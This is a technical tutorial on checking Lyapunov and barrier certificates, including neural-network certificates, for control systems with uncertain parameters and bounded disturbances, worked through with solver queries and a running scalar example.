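# Checking Lyapunov and barrier certificates against uncertain dynamics and disturbance bounds

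## The certificate check, without and with uncertainty

Control engineers use certificates to prove that a machine under automatic control will behave as they intend. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine, and the proof consists of a few inequalities on that number. A Lyapunov function proves stability, which means that the machine settles at its target. A barrier certificate proves safety, which means that the machine never enters a set of states the engineer has marked unsafe. Neither proof requires solving the equations of motion, whose solutions have no formula for most nonlinear systems.

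Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, and sometimes a second network to serve as the controller. Training pushes the inequalities to hold at sample points, but infinitely many states lie between the samples, so the trained function is only a candidate until a solver proves that they hold throughout the region. Even then, the proof applies only to a set of equations, which leave out things like an unweighed payload, gusts of wind, or the error of a model fitted to data. A robust check requires the inequalities to hold for every value these quantities might take. It adds little to the ordinary check, so the ordinary check comes first.

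### The closed loop and its Lyapunov function

A closed loop is a system together with its fixed controller. Suppose the system obeys x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, x' its rate of change and u the control input. Once the controller sets u = π(x), the closed loop is x' = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state. If the controller acts at separate instants, the closed loop is instead a one-step map from the state x to the next state g(x). By convention, the target is the origin, where x' = 0.

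A Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else in some region, and decreasing along the motion everywhere else in that region. The rate of change comes from the chain rule, V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), so one can compute it at a state without following any trajectory from there. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with the energy of a damped pendulum, which friction drains until the pendulum hangs still. (Energy is a slightly awkward choice of V, because it stops falling for an instant whenever the pendulum turns round, and the proof then needs an extra step.)

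A sublevel set contains all states where V is at or below a chosen value c. If the set is bounded and V decreases along trajectories everywhere in it except at the origin, no trajectory can leave, because V would have to rise above c. This makes the set invariant. Every trajectory that starts in the set also converges to the origin, so the set lies within the region of attraction, which contains all states with this property.

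One small system can carry all of this:

x' = -p x + x^3 + d, with V(x) = x^2/2.

The state x is a single number, p is a parameter whose value nobody knows exactly, and d is a disturbance, an unknown input that may change at every instant within a stated bound. Fixing p = 1 and d = 0 gives the nominal system, x' = -x + x^3, which is one of Tedrake's own examples. The first term pulls the state towards zero and the cubic term pushes it away. They balance at x = 0 and at x = ±1. Along the motion

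V' = x · x' = -x^2 + x^4 = -x^2 (1 - x^2),

which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. At x = 0.5 it equals -0.1875; at x = 1.1 it equals +0.2541. Every sublevel set with c below 1/2 is therefore invariant, and together these sets fill the interval from -1 to 1. Nothing larger would do, because a state that starts at 1 stays at 1 and a state beyond it runs off.

A decrease in V over a whole region does not make that region invariant. For example, the map g(x) = -0.9x shrinks the square of the state at every step on the interval from -0.5 to 1, yet it sends x = 1 to -0.9, outside the checked interval. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires, for each state x in a box with V(x) < ρ, that V falls by a fixed fraction in one step and that g(x) is still in the box. In continuous time, the simplest remedy is to choose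 the level c small enough that the sublevel set fits inside the checked region.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate B separates the states where the system may start from those it must avoid. According to *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013), any function works if it is at most zero on every state the system can reach and positive on every unsafe state. In general, nobody can check this directly, because doing so requires knowing the reachable states. The literature contains several usable definitions, which impose stronger conditions involving only the function and the dynamics. As *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses, none of them requires computing the reachable set, so the same inequalities can also account for uncertainty.

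Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, require B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set, and B' ≤ 0 at every state where B = 0. The third condition is meant to stop trajectories from crossing the surface B = 0 and reaching the unsafe set, but the weak inequality still allows some crossings. For example, if x' = 1 and B = x^3, then B' = 3x^2 is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. The condition holds, yet B goes from negative to positive as the state passes through that point. Requiring B' < 0 wherever B = 0 rules this out. So does requiring B' ≤ 0 at all states, as Tedrake does, because B can then never rise above its starting value.

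Li and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, with a function h that is non-negative on the safe set, and they require h' ≥ -αh there for some positive α. Under this rule h may shrink, but no faster than exponentially, so a trajectory that starts with h > 0 never reaches h = 0.

For the nominal system, let the initial set be |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9, and consider B = x^2 - 0.64. B is at most -0.39 on the initial set and at least 0.17 on the unsafe set. At x = ±0.8, where B = 0, its rate of change is B' = 2(-0.64 + 0.4096) = -0.4608, so the certificate is valid. This B is the Lyapunov function rescaled and shifted, but barrier certificates do not depend on an equilibrium. Peruffo and colleagues note that finding one is a more general task that cannot always be reduced to a Lyapunov stability problem.

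### The counterexample query

All these conditions have the form "for every state in the region, the inequalities hold". A solver works on the negation: does any state in the region violate one of them? If no such state exists, the certificate is valid. For Lyapunov functions, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, write the query as follows, with x inside the region:

(sum of the squared state variables ≥ ε) and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0).

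The first bracket excludes a tiny ball around the origin. Both V and V' vanish at the origin, so near it the inequalities hold by margins too small for any numerical method to verify. The query therefore proves nothing inside the ball. A negative answer implies only that trajectories starting in a suitable sublevel set reach the ball and afterwards stay in the smallest sublevel set that encloses it. Proving convergence to the origin itself requires a separate local argument, usually based on the linearised dynamics.

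For barrier certificates, the query covers three possible violations: an initial state with B > 0, an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, or a state with B = 0 and B' ≥ 0. Peruffo and colleagues check the first two before the third, which is the hardest because the states with B = 0 form a thin surface. In both papers, the training loop adds any violating state to the training data and retrains the network until the solver finds no more violations.

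For the nominal system, with the region |x| ≤ 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a solution to the query is an x in the region with x^2 ≥ 0.01 and -x^2 + x^4 ≥ 0. The algebra above shows that no such x exists. The condition V ≤ 0 needs no separate check because it is impossible away from the origin.

### Four families of solver

dReal is the best-known delta-complete solver. It belongs to the class of SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution, here over the real numbers. With polynomials alone an exact answer is possible, and the solver Z3 gives one, but once a formula contains the sine function no algorithm can decide every case. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the difficulty disappears if every variable has a bounded range and the solver may err on one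 side by a chosen amount δ. It returns "unsat", which means that the formula has no solution, exactly and without tolerance, or "δ-sat", which means that the formula has a solution once each constraint is loosened by δ. Where both descriptions are true, either answer is allowed. dReal reaches its answer with interval arithmetic. It computes a range for each expression over a box of inputs, throws away any part of the box where the range excludes a solution, and splits what is left. Take the piece from 0.5 to 0.9 of the nominal query. Treating x^2 and x^4 as independent ranges, -x^2 + x^4 could be as high as 0.6561 - 0.25 = 0.4061, which decides nothing. On the half from 0.5 to 0.7 the ceiling drops to -0.0099 and the solver can discard it; the other half goes after two more rounds of splitting. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also writes out a logical proof of its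 answer, which a theorem prover can check independently.

An "unsat" answer proves the certificate whatever the value of δ, but a "δ-sat" answer may come with a spurious counterexample, a point the solver returns even though the exact condition holds there. With δ = 0.001, the loosened nominal query requires x^2 ≥ 0.009 and -x^2 + x^4 ≥ -0.001. Wherever the first inequality holds in the region, the left side of the second is at most about -0.0089, so no x satisfies both and the solver must return "unsat". With δ = 0.02, the first constraint becomes x^2 ≥ -0.01, which is always true. The ball around the origin is then no longer excluded, and the solver may return x = 0 as a violation of a valid certificate. This is why Chang and colleagues keep δ much smaller than ε.

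The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which grew out of research on neural networks, uses linear-bound propagation with branch and bound to try to prove F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. It bounds each operation in F, such as an activation function or a product, above and below by straight lines, then chains these bounds into one linear lower bound on F, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, that box is finished; if not, the program splits it. Because the bounds keep track of which terms share the same x, they are often much tighter than plain intervals. For F = x^2 - x^4 on the piece from 0.5 to 0.9, the tangent at 0.7 gives x^2 ≥ 1.4x - 0.49, the chord gives x^4 ≤ 1.484x - 0.6795, and subtracting yields F ≥ 0.1895 - 0.084x, which is at least 0.11. This takes one step, whereas the intervals needed three rounds of splitting. Since the verifier accepts only boxes, Li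 and colleagues turn "if V(x) ≤ c then V decreases" into "V decreases or V(x) > c" at every point of a surrounding box. The program first searches for a violation by gradient descent, then computes bounds, then splits until a time limit. It reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means the certificate has been neither proved nor disproved.

Sum-of-squares programs apply when the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and finding such a decomposition is a convex optimisation problem. To prove a decrease on a sublevel set, one looks for a sum of squares λ(x) such that -V'(x) + λ(x)(V(x) - c) is also a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ c, the added term is at most zero, so -V' must be non-negative there. For the nominal system with c = 0.405, which is again |x| ≤ 0.9, choosing λ = 2x^2 reduces the expression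 to 0.19x^2, which proves V' ≤ -0.19x^2 on the whole set. The method can miss valid certificates, since some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. It also runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the resulting errors can make a certificate invalid. Peruffo and colleagues used the software SOSTOOLS to generate barrier certificates for eight benchmark systems and obtained candidates for five. Z3 verified one of these, found a real counterexample to another, and ran out of time on the other three.

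Mixed-integer programs suit networks built from piecewise-linear functions, especially ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A 0-1 variable indicates which piece is active, and everything else is linear. The optimiser searches for the largest violation of the condition, and a maximum below zero proves the certificate. The restriction to piecewise-linear functions is severe. Even the running example violates it because it contains x^3, so the user would have to approximate the cubic with straight segments and account for the approximation error.

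### Adding the unknown quantities

Now let p range over an interval from p_min to p_max and let d take any value with |d| ≤ D. These ranges make up the uncertainty set. The derivative of V picks up both quantities, and the robust condition reads:

for every x in the region except the origin, every p and every d in their ranges, -p x^2 + x^4 + x d < 0.

V does not depend on p or d, so the same V has to work for every allowed value of p and d. Tedrake calls this a common Lyapunov function. A failed robust check does not show that the real system is unstable, because a family of systems can be stable member by member, and even under changing parameters, without sharing a Lyapunov function of the simple form the engineer has chosen.

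Negating the condition requires no new logic, because if it does not hold for every x, p and d, it fails for some x, p and d. The solver therefore searches for x, p and d in their ranges, with x^2 ≥ ε, such that -p x^2 + x^4 + x d ≥ 0. The query has three real variables instead of one, but the solver does not have to distinguish the state from the unknowns. Li and colleagues check robustness this way, over a box of states and disturbances together.

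That convenience depends on the controller being fixed. If the engineer asks whether some controller setting works for all states and disturbances, the negation still contains a "for every", and a solver for plain existence questions cannot handle it. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, built delta-complete procedures for such mixed formulas, which required combining interval methods with counterexample-guided search and numerical optimisation. The inner quantifier can sometimes be removed. When a barrier condition requires only that some admissible input exists at each state, and the expression is linear in that input, Li and colleagues evaluate it at the corners of the input set and take the maximum.

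A solution of the robust query gives the parameter and disturbance values that cause the violation, along with the state. If p may be as low as 0.7, then x = 0.9, p = 0.7, d = 0 gives V' = -0.567 + 0.6561 = +0.0891, so the region |x| ≤ 0.9, which passed for p = 1, fails. A smaller region would fix this. The disturbance causes a different problem. At x = 0.1, with p = 1 and d = 0.2, V' is +0.0101. A weaker disturbance only moves the violation closer to the origin, so shrinking the region does not help.

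## Describing the uncertainty: sets, constants and time-varying quantities

The robust condition for the running example gave p and d each an interval. These intervals specify the possible values and also how the values may change while the system runs. If the engineer makes the uncertainty set too large in either respect, the solver rejects certificates that would have been good enough for the real machine, and if the set is too small, the proof doesn't apply to that machine.

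### Boxes, balls and polytopes

A box gives each unknown quantity its own interval. Boxes are the common choice because engineers usually know tolerances one at a time and solvers take boxes as input. A ball limits the length of a vector of unknowns. It suits a gust of wind with maximum speed D that may come from any direction. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and the square around it would also contain diagonal gusts of speed 1.41D, which never occur. A polytope is a set with flat faces, described by linear inequalities that can express a relation between unknowns.

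Such a relation can enlarge the region where a certificate holds. If the cubic term of the running example has its own coefficient, so that x' = -p x + q x^3, then V' = -x^2 (p - q x^2), which is negative for nonzero x as long as x^2 < p/q. Suppose p and q both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The worst corner of this box is p = 0.8, q = 1.2, and the certificate holds only for |x| < 0.816. Now suppose x is a velocity and both coefficients are forces divided by the same unmeasured mass. A heavy load then lowers both together, and measurements might show that they never differ by more than 0.1. The inequality |p - q| ≤ 0.1 reduces the box to a diagonal band with six corners. The worst is p = 0.8, q = 0.9, and the certificate now holds for |x| < 0.943. At x = 0.9, the worst V' is +0.139 over the box and -0.058 over the band. More than half the area of the box consists of pairs that cannot occur, and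 only those pairs make V' positive at x = 0.9. The smallest disc that contains the band has radius 0.283 and gives |x| < 0.813, slightly worse than the box.

The same waste arises when one unknown enters the dynamics in several places. If the equations contain both θ and θ^2, with θ between 0 and 1, bounding each term separately gives a box that fills the unit square, although the possible pairs lie on a curve. Topcu, Packard and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation*, enclose the curve between two linear bounds chosen to minimize the volume between them. For θ^2 these are θ above and θ - 1/4 below, which reduces the area from 1 to 1/4. Many checks go through the corners of a box or polytope one by one, so the computation they need depends on the number of corners, which is 2^n for a box in n parameters.

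Some unknowns cannot be written as a list of parameters p. A motor that lags or an arm that flexes slightly, for example, has internal states that the model leaves out. In *Stability region estimation for systems with unmodeled dynamics*, Topcu, Packard and colleagues describe such a component by how it can change a signal, for instance by a limit on the size of its output relative to its input, and combine this with uncertain parameters in one analysis. The error of a learned model is an unknown function of the state and needs a bound over a region. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no bounded set contains it.

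### An unknown constant and a quantity that varies

In the robust query, p can take a different value at each state, so its value at x = 0.5 does not restrict its value at x = 0.6. If V does not depend on p and the query has no solution, V therefore falls however p varies, even if p jumps many times a second. This is the right guarantee for the friction under a robot that rolls from carpet onto tile. For a payload that weighs the same throughout the flight, the guarantee is stronger than the engineer needs, and a certificate can fail the check for that reason alone.

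The running example does not show the difference between constant and time-varying p. With d = 0 and p between 0.7 and 1.3, the region of attraction for each constant p is |x| < √p, so the states common to all of them are |x| < 0.837. The common V = x^2/2 certifies the same interval under arbitrary variation of p. The two results agree because the system has only one state variable, so the same p is worst at every point on the way back to zero. In a system with two state variables, the state can circle the origin, and the worst p may change along the way.

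Lecture slides from TU Delft contain a well-chosen example (semicolons separate the rows of each matrix):

A1 = [-1 10; -100 -1], A2 = [-1 100; -10 -1].

Let the unknown parameter s, between 0 and 1, mix them as (1 - s)A1 + sA2. With a = 10 + 90s and b = 100 - 90s the dynamics are

x1' = -x1 + a x2, x2' = -b x1 - x2.

The eigenvalues are -1 ± i√(ab). Their real part is -1 for every s, so each fixed mixture is stable, and testing any number of fixed values of s would reveal no problem. The state spirals clockwise into the origin along a shrinking ellipse whose shape depends on s. The ellipse is 3.16 times as tall as it is wide under A1, and 3.16 times as wide as it is tall under A2.

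Now let A2 act wherever x1 and x2 have the same sign and A1 wherever the signs differ. A trajectory that starts at (0, 1) follows the wide ellipse of A2 for a quarter turn and meets the horizontal axis at 3.01, a little short of 3.16 because of the decay. There A1 takes over, and its tall ellipse leads down to (0, -9.05). After a full turn, which lasts about 0.2 time units, the state is back on the upper vertical axis, 82 times as far out as it began. (The opposite rule would shrink the distance by a factor of 3.3 every quarter turn.)

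No common Lyapunov function can exist for this pair, whether quadratic, polynomial or neural. Let v be the point (0, 1). Because the dynamics are linear, the trajectory that starts at v/82 reaches v one turn later. A common V would decrease along this trajectory, so V(v) < V(v/82). By the same reasoning, V(v/82) < V(v/82^2), and so on. These values increase towards V(0) = 0 as the points approach the origin, so V(v) must be negative, but a Lyapunov function has to be positive at v. Restricting the check to a smaller region would not help, because the argument can start from a point arbitrarily close to the origin.

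For linear systems the converse is also true. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, review the theorem that a common Lyapunov function exists exactly when the system is exponentially stable, at a uniform rate, under every switching pattern. So if s can jump arbitrarily, requiring a common V excludes no stable system, but requiring V to be quadratic excludes some. Those systems have only non-quadratic common functions, whose level curves can be arbitrarily complicated. I think this is one of the better reasons to use a neural network as the certificate, though the theorem guarantees only that some function exists, not that we can find one. Shorten and colleagues also report that switching among the corner systems can bring the state arbitrarily close to any point it could reach by arbitrary variation over the whole range. Jumping between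 the two ends of the interval for s is therefore as bad as any other variation within the interval.

Simulating the system with s oscillating at various frequencies is a poor substitute for the check, because a system can converge under every periodic pattern and still not be uniformly stable under arbitrary switching. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (Morris, 2025) gives an example with four state variables and four matrices.

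Some uncertain quantities are neither constant nor free to jump at any time. Switching between stable systems always preserves stability if it is slow enough, and *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a way to prove this with a separate Lyapunov function for each mode. Whenever the system re-enters a mode, that mode's function must be no higher than when the system last left it. For the two matrices above, take V1 = 10 x1^2 + x2^2 and V2 = x1^2 + 10 x2^2. Each falls as e^(-2t) while its own matrix acts, and neither is ever more than ten times the other. Leaving a mode and returning can therefore raise its function by at most a factor of 100. A stay of 2.31 time units in the other mode cancels that increase, whereas the diverging trajectory switched every 0.05 time units.

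An engineer may instead know where switches occur. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) considers another pair of stable matrices whose switched system diverges under arbitrary switching. When switches were allowed only in two small squares, one for each direction of switching between the matrices, the training algorithm found a set of neural Lyapunov functions on a disc of radius 6, excluding a small disc around the origin.

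### Certificates that depend on the parameter

If p is constant but unknown, the certificate may depend on it. The condition becomes ∇V(x, p) · f(x, p) < 0, with the gradient taken over x alone, for every p and every x except the origin. The query has the same variables as before. For the two-matrix example a suitable function is

V(x, s) = b x1^2 + a x2^2, with a = 10 + 90s and b = 100 - 90s.

In the derivative of V along the motion, the cross terms +2ab x1x2 and -2ab x1x2 cancel, which leaves V' = -2V for every fixed s. The family therefore has a very simple parameter-dependent certificate, even though it has no common one.

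Nobody can evaluate V(x, s) without knowing s, so using it takes some care. The sublevel set V(x, s) ≤ 100 is a tall ellipse for s = 0 and a wide one for s = 1. When s is unknown, the certified states are those in the intersection of all the ellipses, which just includes the point (0, 1). This intersection is not invariant, since under A2 the trajectory from (0, 1) reaches x1 = 3.01, far outside the tall ellipse, before it returns. The trajectory does stay in the ellipse for its own s, so the solver must check the condition over a region that contains the ellipses for all s, and any safety claim must account for their whole union.

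*Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) avoids the intersection by using two functions. One is independent of p and defines a set that is invariant for every p, and the other, which may depend on p, proves convergence inside that set. The resulting region does not change with p. The method cannot succeed on the two-matrix example, because a set that is invariant for every fixed s would also contain the switched trajectory, which diverges.

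When p drifts, V(x, p) changes even if the state stands still, and the chain rule adds a term:

V' = ∇V · f(x, p) + (∂V/∂p) p'.

If the drift speed is known to be at most r, the check treats p' as another unknown between -r and r. In the example, the total derivative of V is -2V + 90(x2^2 - x1^2)s'. The worst cases lie on the axes, at the ends of the range of s, where V can be as small as 10 times the squared distance from the origin. The drift term then stays below 2V as long as 90r < 20, or r < 0.222. The certificate therefore remains valid if s needs more than about 4.5 time units to go from 0 to 1. Setting r = 0 gives the constant case. If r can be arbitrarily large, ∂V/∂p must be zero, which gives the common V.

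In their region-of-attraction paper, Topcu and colleagues split the parameter set into cells and find a separate V, independent of p, for each cell, so the certificate is piecewise constant in p. The alternative is to let V depend polynomially on p, but this adds the parameters as variables to the sum-of-squares program, which can make it much larger, and it is hard to guess which terms to include. In one of their examples, neither a single V for the whole set nor the first few rounds of splitting certified any region, but further splitting did. They also run simulations, because any trajectory that fails to converge gives an upper bound on the region that a certificate could prove. The gap between this bound and the certified region shows whether more splitting could help.

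The number of cells needed depends on how fast the shape of V must change with p. For the two matrices, the function x1^2 + x2^2 is matched to s = 0.5 and works for s from 0.489 to 0.511. Covering the whole range takes about fifty cells if each uses a quadratic function of this kind, matched to the middle of the cell. Each cell's certificate allows s to vary arbitrarily inside the cell, but none covers a parameter that crosses from one cell into the next.

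If a controller estimates an unknown parameter while running, the certificate can use the estimate in place of the true value. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2023) do this for barrier certificates in *Synthesis and verification of robust-adaptive safe controllers*, with constant parameters in a box. Their function φ depends on the state and the estimate, and is non-negative on the safe side. To allow for a wrong estimate, they require φ to stay above a margin equal to the square of the largest possible estimation error divided by 2γ, where γ sets how fast the estimate adapts. With one parameter between 0.8 and 1.2 and γ = 1, the largest error is 0.4 and the margin is 0.08. Faster adaptation shrinks the margin. The proof covers only a controller that uses the same rule to update the estimate, because that rule is part of the closed loop. Liu and colleagues report that every simulated run on polynomial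 systems with up to seven state variables stayed safe, and that performance was up to 55% better than with a controller designed for the worst case alone.

### When the equilibrium moves

All of these stability certificates assume that the origin is an equilibrium for every value of the parameter. In the running example, p satisfies this assumption because it multiplies x, but many real parameters do not. For example, if a motor holds a pendulum at an angle with a torque computed for the expected mass, a heavier bob sags to a different angle, and no Lyapunov function centred on the intended angle can pass the check.

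A constant d has this effect in the running example. With p = 1 and d = 0.2, the nearby solution of -x + x^3 + 0.2 = 0 is x* = 0.209. The positive V' that appeared at x = 0.1 was no sign of instability, since the state was simply moving from 0.1 towards its new resting place. Centring the certificate there, with V = (x - x*)^2/2, gives

V' = -(x - x*)^2 (1 - x^2 - x x* - x*^2),

which is negative from x* up to 0.879, where the state meets an unstable equilibrium. On the other side it is negative down to -1.088. This is again a certificate that depends on an unknown quantity, now through x*. Where x* has no formula, the solver can carry it as an extra variable, tied to the parameters by the equilibrium equation and confined to a range that contains only the intended solution.

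The remedy works when d is constant but fails when d drifts, even slowly. In the two-matrix example, the drift term shrank with the square of the distance to the origin, as fast as the decay did, so a small enough r was harmless. Here the drift moves the equilibrium x*, and its contribution to V' shrinks only in proportion to the distance from x*, so it always exceeds the decay close to x*. If d rises past 0.2 at a rate of 0.01 per time unit, the state trails the moving equilibrium by about 0.013 and never reaches it.

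Convergence to a set can still be proved. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) let the disturbance take a new value from a bounded set at every step. They replace the equilibrium with a robust invariant set, which the state cannot leave under any allowed disturbance. They then train a neural network to estimate which starting states converge to that set without violating the state constraints, and certify the estimate with conditions that dReal or alpha-beta-CROWN can check.

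## Choosing a condition that can hold under persistent disturbance

If a disturbance never dies out, the ordinary Lyapunov condition fails for every candidate function, and a correct solver will always find a violation close to the target. The engineer has to check a weaker condition, and the choice of condition determines what the proof guarantees. From here on, the running example is x' = -p x + x^3 + d, with p between 0.8 and 1.2 and |d| ≤ 0.05, where p and d may change at any time.

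### Why strict decrease fails near the target

Suppose the state is at the origin and d is not zero. Then x' = d, so the state leaves the origin. V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so V increases. This is true for any V, quadratic or neural, so training cannot prevent it.

How far the failure extends depends on V. A smooth V has its minimum at the origin, so its gradient vanishes there and grows roughly in proportion to the distance. The nominal velocity also vanishes there. The decrease it produces is a product of two small quantities and shrinks with the square of the distance, whereas the disturbance keeps its full size and its contribution ∇V · d shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Close enough to the origin, the disturbance wins. In the running system with V = x^2/2, the worst case has p = 0.8 and d pushing outwards:

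worst V' = -0.8x^2 + x^4 + 0.05|x| = -|x| (0.8|x| - |x|^3 - 0.05).

The bracket is positive only for |x| between about 0.063 and 0.861.

| \|x\| | V' with p = 1, d = 0 | worst V' over p, d = 0 | worst V' over p and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | -0.0009 | -0.0007 | +0.0008 |
| 0.10 | -0.0099 | -0.0079 | -0.0029 |
| 0.50 | -0.1875 | -0.1375 | -0.1125 |
| 0.86 | -0.1926 | -0.0447 | -0.0017 |
| 0.88 | -0.1747 | -0.0198 | +0.0242 |
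| 0.90 | -0.1539 | +0.0081 | +0.0531 |

The uncertain parameter reduces the outer limit from 1 to 0.894. The disturbance reduces it further, to 0.861, and also makes the inequality false in a region around the origin. The nominal query excluded a small ball there only for numerical reasons, but with the disturbance, the excluded set must cover that whole region.

### Decrease outside an inner set

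The most direct repair is to require a decrease only in a shell. Choose two levels c1 < c2 and require, for every allowed p and d,

V' ≤ -κV wherever c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2,

with some κ > 0. Li and colleagues give this condition for a closed loop without disturbance, and it carries over once it holds for every element of the uncertainty set. If the outer sublevel set sticks out of the checked box, they also require the velocity to point inwards, or at least not outwards, where the set meets the faces of the box.

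While the state is in the shell, V decreases whatever value the disturbance takes, so V cannot rise through c1 or c2 and both sublevel sets are invariant. A trajectory that starts in the shell satisfies V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(-κt) for as long as it stays there, so it reaches the inner set within time ln(c2/c1)/κ.

For the running system, consider the shell from |x| = 0.07 to |x| = 0.85. The worst-case ratio of V' to V is -2(0.8 - x^2 - 0.05/|x|), which is closest to zero at the outer edge, where it equals -0.037. So κ = 0.037, and every trajectory starting in the shell enters |x| ≤ 0.07 within 134 time units. The true worst case takes less than 9. The bound is loose because a single κ has to hold at the slowest point, and dividing the shell into several rings, each with its own κ, would tighten it. The inner set |x| ≤ 0.07 is almost as small as possible. With p = 0.8 and a constant d = 0.05, the state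 can rest at 0.063, so no proof could guarantee convergence to an interval around zero that excludes that point. The outer edge is also near its limit, because the same p and d give an unstable equilibrium at 0.861, beyond which the state diverges. In more than one dimension the certified sets are rarely this tight, because the level sets of V seldom have the same shape as the set in which the disturbance can hold the state.

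A larger disturbance bound D narrows the shell from both sides. The inward push 0.8|x| - |x|^3 is greatest at |x| = 0.516, where it equals 0.275. If D exceeds that value, a constant disturbance of magnitude D with p = 0.8 drives the state out of every interval around zero, so no certificate can prove that the state stays in one.

### Input-to-state stability

The shell condition applies to only one value of D and must be checked again if D changes. Input-to-state stability covers a range of disturbance sizes with one inequality. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) explains that the distance from the origin is bounded by the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and decays to zero with time, and one that grows with the largest disturbance. A suitable Lyapunov function proves the property. Its derivative may be positive, but only by an amount that depends on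 the disturbance.

On |x| ≤ 0.6, the factor 0.8 - x^2 in the running system is at least 0.44, so V' ≤ -0.44x^2 + |x||d|. The product |x||d| is at most 0.22x^2 + d^2/0.88, because the difference between the two is a perfect square. Substituting gives

V' ≤ -0.44V + 1.14d^2.

If |d| never exceeds D, V(t) is at most e^(-0.44t)V(0) + 2.58D^2. In terms of the state,

|x(t)| ≤ e^(-0.22t)|x(0)| + 2.27D.

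This estimate holds for every D up to 0.264, the inward push at |x| = 0.6, because a disturbance no larger than that cannot drive the state out of the interval. With D = 0 it gives ordinary convergence to the origin. If the disturbance fades away during the run, restarting the estimate at later times with smaller D shows that the state again converges to zero. The shell check guarantees neither result. However, the estimate is loose. For D = 0.05 the bound settles at 2.27D, or 0.114, nearly twice the true 0.063. The factor 2.27 depends on the region, approaching 1.25 on very small intervals and rising to 12.9 on |x| ≤ 0.85.

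*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) applies the same idea to one-step maps. It requires V to be at least |x|^2 and to change in each step by at most -|x|^2 + γ|w|^2, where w is the disturbance, and it searches for the smallest γ with sum-of-squares programs. Dissipation inequalities generalise this condition. A finite γ proves input-to-state stability. γ = 0 would mean that the system converges to the origin despite the disturbance, so it cannot work if the disturbance can push the state off the origin.

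Incremental input-to-state stability is a variant that helps when the disturbance moves the equilibrium, leaving no fixed target to measure from. It bounds the distance between two trajectories by a decaying term that depends on the difference in their starting states, plus a term that depends on the difference in their inputs. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) works with this property in discrete time. It assumes that trajectories never leave the state space under study, so this invariance has to be shown separately.

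### One-step maps

A continuous-time trajectory must cross a set's boundary to leave it, but a discrete-time step can jump over the shell between an inner and an outer set. A decrease in the shell therefore does not stop a state in the unchecked inner set from landing outside the outer one. This problem arises even without disturbance in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), because the check excludes a small ball around the origin. The paper uses a bound on how strongly the next state depends on the present one to limit how far a single step can go from the ball, and it requires all states within that distance to lie inside the certified set. Trajectories then converge to within any desired distance of the origin, provided the ball is small enough.

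With a disturbance w, Li and colleagues check an inequality on the whole sublevel set, including its centre:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 - k)V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ v and v/k ≤ ρ.

Here f is the one-step closed loop, k lies between 0 and 1, ψ limits how much the disturbance can add to V in a step, and v is the largest value of ψ that the disturbance set allows. The inequality has to hold for every x in the checked box with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed w, and f(x, w) has to stay in the box. The conclusion is that V never exceeds ρ. Li and colleagues state this theorem without proof, but one line of algebra is enough. If V(x) ≤ ρ, then

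V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 - k)ρ + v ≤ (1 - k)ρ + kρ = ρ,

so the next state is in the same set and the argument repeats. Applying the inequality n times gives more than invariance:

V(x_n) ≤ (1 - k)^n V(x_0) + v/k.

The first term decays to zero, so v/k is the level of the inner set. If ψ(0) ≤ 0 and there is no disturbance, the second term disappears and the whole set lies in the region of attraction.

The one-step map x + 0.1(-p x + x^3 + d) approximates the differential equation of the running system, so a proof about the map does not prove the same property for the differential equation. We can use V = |x| because the condition involves no derivative. For |x| ≤ ρ, the next |x| is at most (0.92 + 0.1ρ^2)|x| + 0.1|d|. Hence k = 0.08 - 0.1ρ^2 and v = 0.005, and the requirement v/k ≤ ρ becomes 0.05 ≤ 0.8ρ - ρ^3. This is the same inequality as in the continuous-time check, so ρ has the same limits, 0.063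 and 0.861.

However, a large ρ gives only a weak convergence guarantee. For ρ = 0.86, the contraction k is only 0.006 and v/k = 0.828. The state approaches 0.828 or less, so it eventually drops below 0.83, and a second check can use ρ = 0.83, where v/k = 0.450. Two more checks, at ρ = 0.46 and ρ = 0.09, lower the bound to 0.085 and then 0.063. Together, these four easy checks prove the final bound of 0.063, which one check with a single k cannot do.

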